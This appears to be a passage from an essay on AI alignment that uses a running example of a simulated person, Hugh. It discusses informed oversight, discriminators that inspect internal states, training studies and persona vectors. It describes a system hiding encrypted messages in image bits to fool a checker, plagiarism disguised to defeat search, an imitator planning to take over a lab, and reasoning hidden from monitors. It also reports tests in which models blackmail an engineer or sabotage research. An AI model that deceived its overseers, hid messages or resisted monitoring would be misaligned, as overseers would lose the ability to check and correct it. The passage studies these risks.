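Hugh can approve a step only if he can tell what it does. Christiano called the task of making this possible "informed oversight". Being more intelligent than the system is not enough. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a system that writes novels could copy an existing book and reword it just enough to defeat a text search, and a much more intelligent reader might never find the original.

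In a second, more extreme example, one system draws pictures of cats and another checks them for secret messages. The first could encrypt a message and hide it in the least significant bits of an image, which ought to be random anyway. Without the recipient's private key, the checker can't tell the message from noise, however intelligent it is.

One proposal is to train the system to produce a report along with each action. The novelist would list the books it had borrowed from, even if this lowered its score. An approval predictor might report that the simulated Hugh had never considered the garden chairs. It is hard to decide what a report has to contain. A list of books exposes plagiarism but not a hidden message, and Taylor and colleagues don't know what form of report would expose faults that nobody has thought of.

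A reader of Christiano's proposal suggested that the overseer give low ratings to any action they don't understand. Another participant replied that every action has many consequences the overseer understands and many they don't, so it isn't clear which actions this rule would allow.

The overseer could instead look directly at the system's thinking and use all the information the system has. *Informed oversight*, an online note, objects that the overseer would have to understand how the system's mind is organised. Christiano hoped to get around this by having the system share its weights with a second network that explains what the system is doing, so that the second network would have access to the same knowledge.

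### A discriminator that looks inside

In the discussion of Krueger's argument about imperfect planners, one commenter proposed training the imitator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the imitator's actions from a real person's. If the imitator planned to take over an AI laboratory, which the person it imitates would never do, the discriminator should detect the difference. A discriminator that receives only actions might miss a subtle plan, so the commenter would also give it the imitator's internal states. It should then be able to recognise a harmful plan, because it would be at least as capable as the imitator and recognising such a plan shouldn't be harder than inventing it.

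Krueger didn't expect anyone to have a discriminator this good in time. He was worried about the systems people might build in the coming decades, and thought an ideal discriminator was useful mainly for intellectual progress. Taylor and colleagues point out that a weak discriminator, which can judge grammar but not content, trains the imitator to write grammatical nonsense.

The discriminator can compare the imitator's emails with Hugh's, but it can't compare their internal states, because Hugh has no network activity. It would therefore need some other way to learn what non-human planning looks like inside a network. A slightly distorted simulated Hugh would be especially hard to detect, because his planning would look human.

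Tools for examining networks have improved since these exchanges. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to turn a language model's internal activity into written explanations without needing examples of correct ones. Hugh could read such an explanation, but he would still need some assurance that it was accurate.

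Developers increasingly need these tools because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An approval predictor might therefore write a sensible deliberation in Hugh's style while a different process determines the rating.

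### Teaching the reasons behind a judgement

Developers could also try to train better aims into the model from the start. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It tested ways to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training, averaged over the three tests.

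| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very like the test. Examples of good reasoning worked far better than examples of good behaviour alone. The advice in the last row was even more efficient, although it consisted of ordinary conversations in which the user, not the model, had to decide what to do. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. The quality of the advice mattered a great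 deal, as the rate was 19% without this rewriting.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on expectations it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs, and that the stories changed those expectations. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

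Training directly on dilemmas like the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour, while the model trained on advice did best. Similarly, after training on artificial dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful about the field. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the obvious kind of training generalised badly. But the successes they reported came from older models, and Lindsey's assessment is a reason to doubt that teaching reasons will be enough for newer ones.

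For an approval predictor, the natural equivalent is to have Hugh explain some of his ratings. If he writes that he approved of the evasive replies on his lawyer's advice, the predictor is less likely to infer that he likes misleading customers. Explanations can correct errors about his motives that more ratings alone might not. But they help only as far as Hugh understands himself, and the interview studies suggest that people's stated values predict their choices poorly when money is at stake.

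Anthropic can decide what Claude's character should be, but a simulated Hugh has to match a real person. Training the simulation on stories about admirable people might make it kinder and more patient than Hugh is. That could improve an assistant, but it would make the simulation's predictions of Hugh less accurate.

### Watching for a change of character

Developers might notice such errors using the persona vectors from Anthropic's 2025 work. The researchers find the vector for a trait by comparing a network's activity when the model shows the trait with its activity when it doesn't. They can then track the trait during a conversation or during training, pick out training examples likely to strengthen it, and push the activity back towards its earlier level. Lu and colleagues tested a related correction, activation capping, on the Assistant axis.

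Developers could look for a vector that distinguishes a Hugh who is wary of suppliers from one who trusts them. If the simulation shifted sharply along that vector in the third hour of a deliberation, they could stop the run and ask the real Hugh about the thoughts just before the shift. This might catch accumulated error long before it affected a rating.

The method works only for traits that somebody has thought to measure. It also doesn't distinguish a mistake from a change of mind. The real Hugh might become less wary after three hours because he has read the contract carefully, and holding the vector at its starting value would then make the simulation less faithful. Pausing to ask him seems safer than correcting the network automatically, though it takes more of his time.

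### Doing without models of people

Kumar and Garrabrant would avoid the problem by building some AI systems that don't model people. Their main argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* is that people can check the work of such systems more reliably. They imagine a system that designs public transport for a new city and produces plans that look good to the people who inspect them. If the system knows about transport but not about people, their approval is strong evidence that the plans are good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found plans that look better than they are.

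As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 plans are good and 18 of those look good. If 8 of the 80 bad plans also look good, then 69% of the good-looking plans are good. If the system's knowledge of its inspectors makes 40 of the bad plans look good instead of 8, the share falls to 31%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for an exam by studying old papers, which makes the student's mark a weaker measure of how well they know the subject.

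They also expect ordinary programming errors to be more dangerous in a system that knows what people want. If a mistake reversed the sign of its objective, such a system might pursue what people most want to avoid, whereas a system that solves abstract puzzles would only solve them badly. Accurate knowledge of people also makes it easier for a system to manipulate them. And someone could extort a system that cares about human values by threatening those values.

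*Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges that avoiding models of people has drawbacks. Without such a model, developers must specify a useful task completely, and they usually leave out something they care about. Even a seemingly neutral task contains information about people, since a transport system is for passengers and a puzzle reflects whoever designed it. Copying some human abilities may also be the best way to get good performance. The essay concludes that developers should model people either very well or not at all, and should decide which early.

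Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, discussed the case with Garrabrant in 2021. Shah mainly objected that avoiding human models rules out human oversight of a system's reasoning, because a system supervised like this will probably learn about its supervisors in order to satisfy them. Giving up that oversight could be a serious loss, since it might be what keeps the system from learning to think in harmful ways. Garrabrant replied that both dangers deserve some effort and that far fewer people were working on avoiding human models. Shah thought a path to success with very little human modelling was much less likely, and wanted most of the work to go into oversight.

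They disagreed less about which tasks to give AI systems. Shah favoured pushing AI towards work such as physics and engineering, which needs little knowledge of people, ahead of sales and marketing. In Hugh's business, a system could forecast stock levels and the cost of each ordering schedule without any model of Hugh, and leave him to choose. But it could not answer his suppliers without such a model, and Hugh would have to make every choice that Arthur was supposed to make for him.
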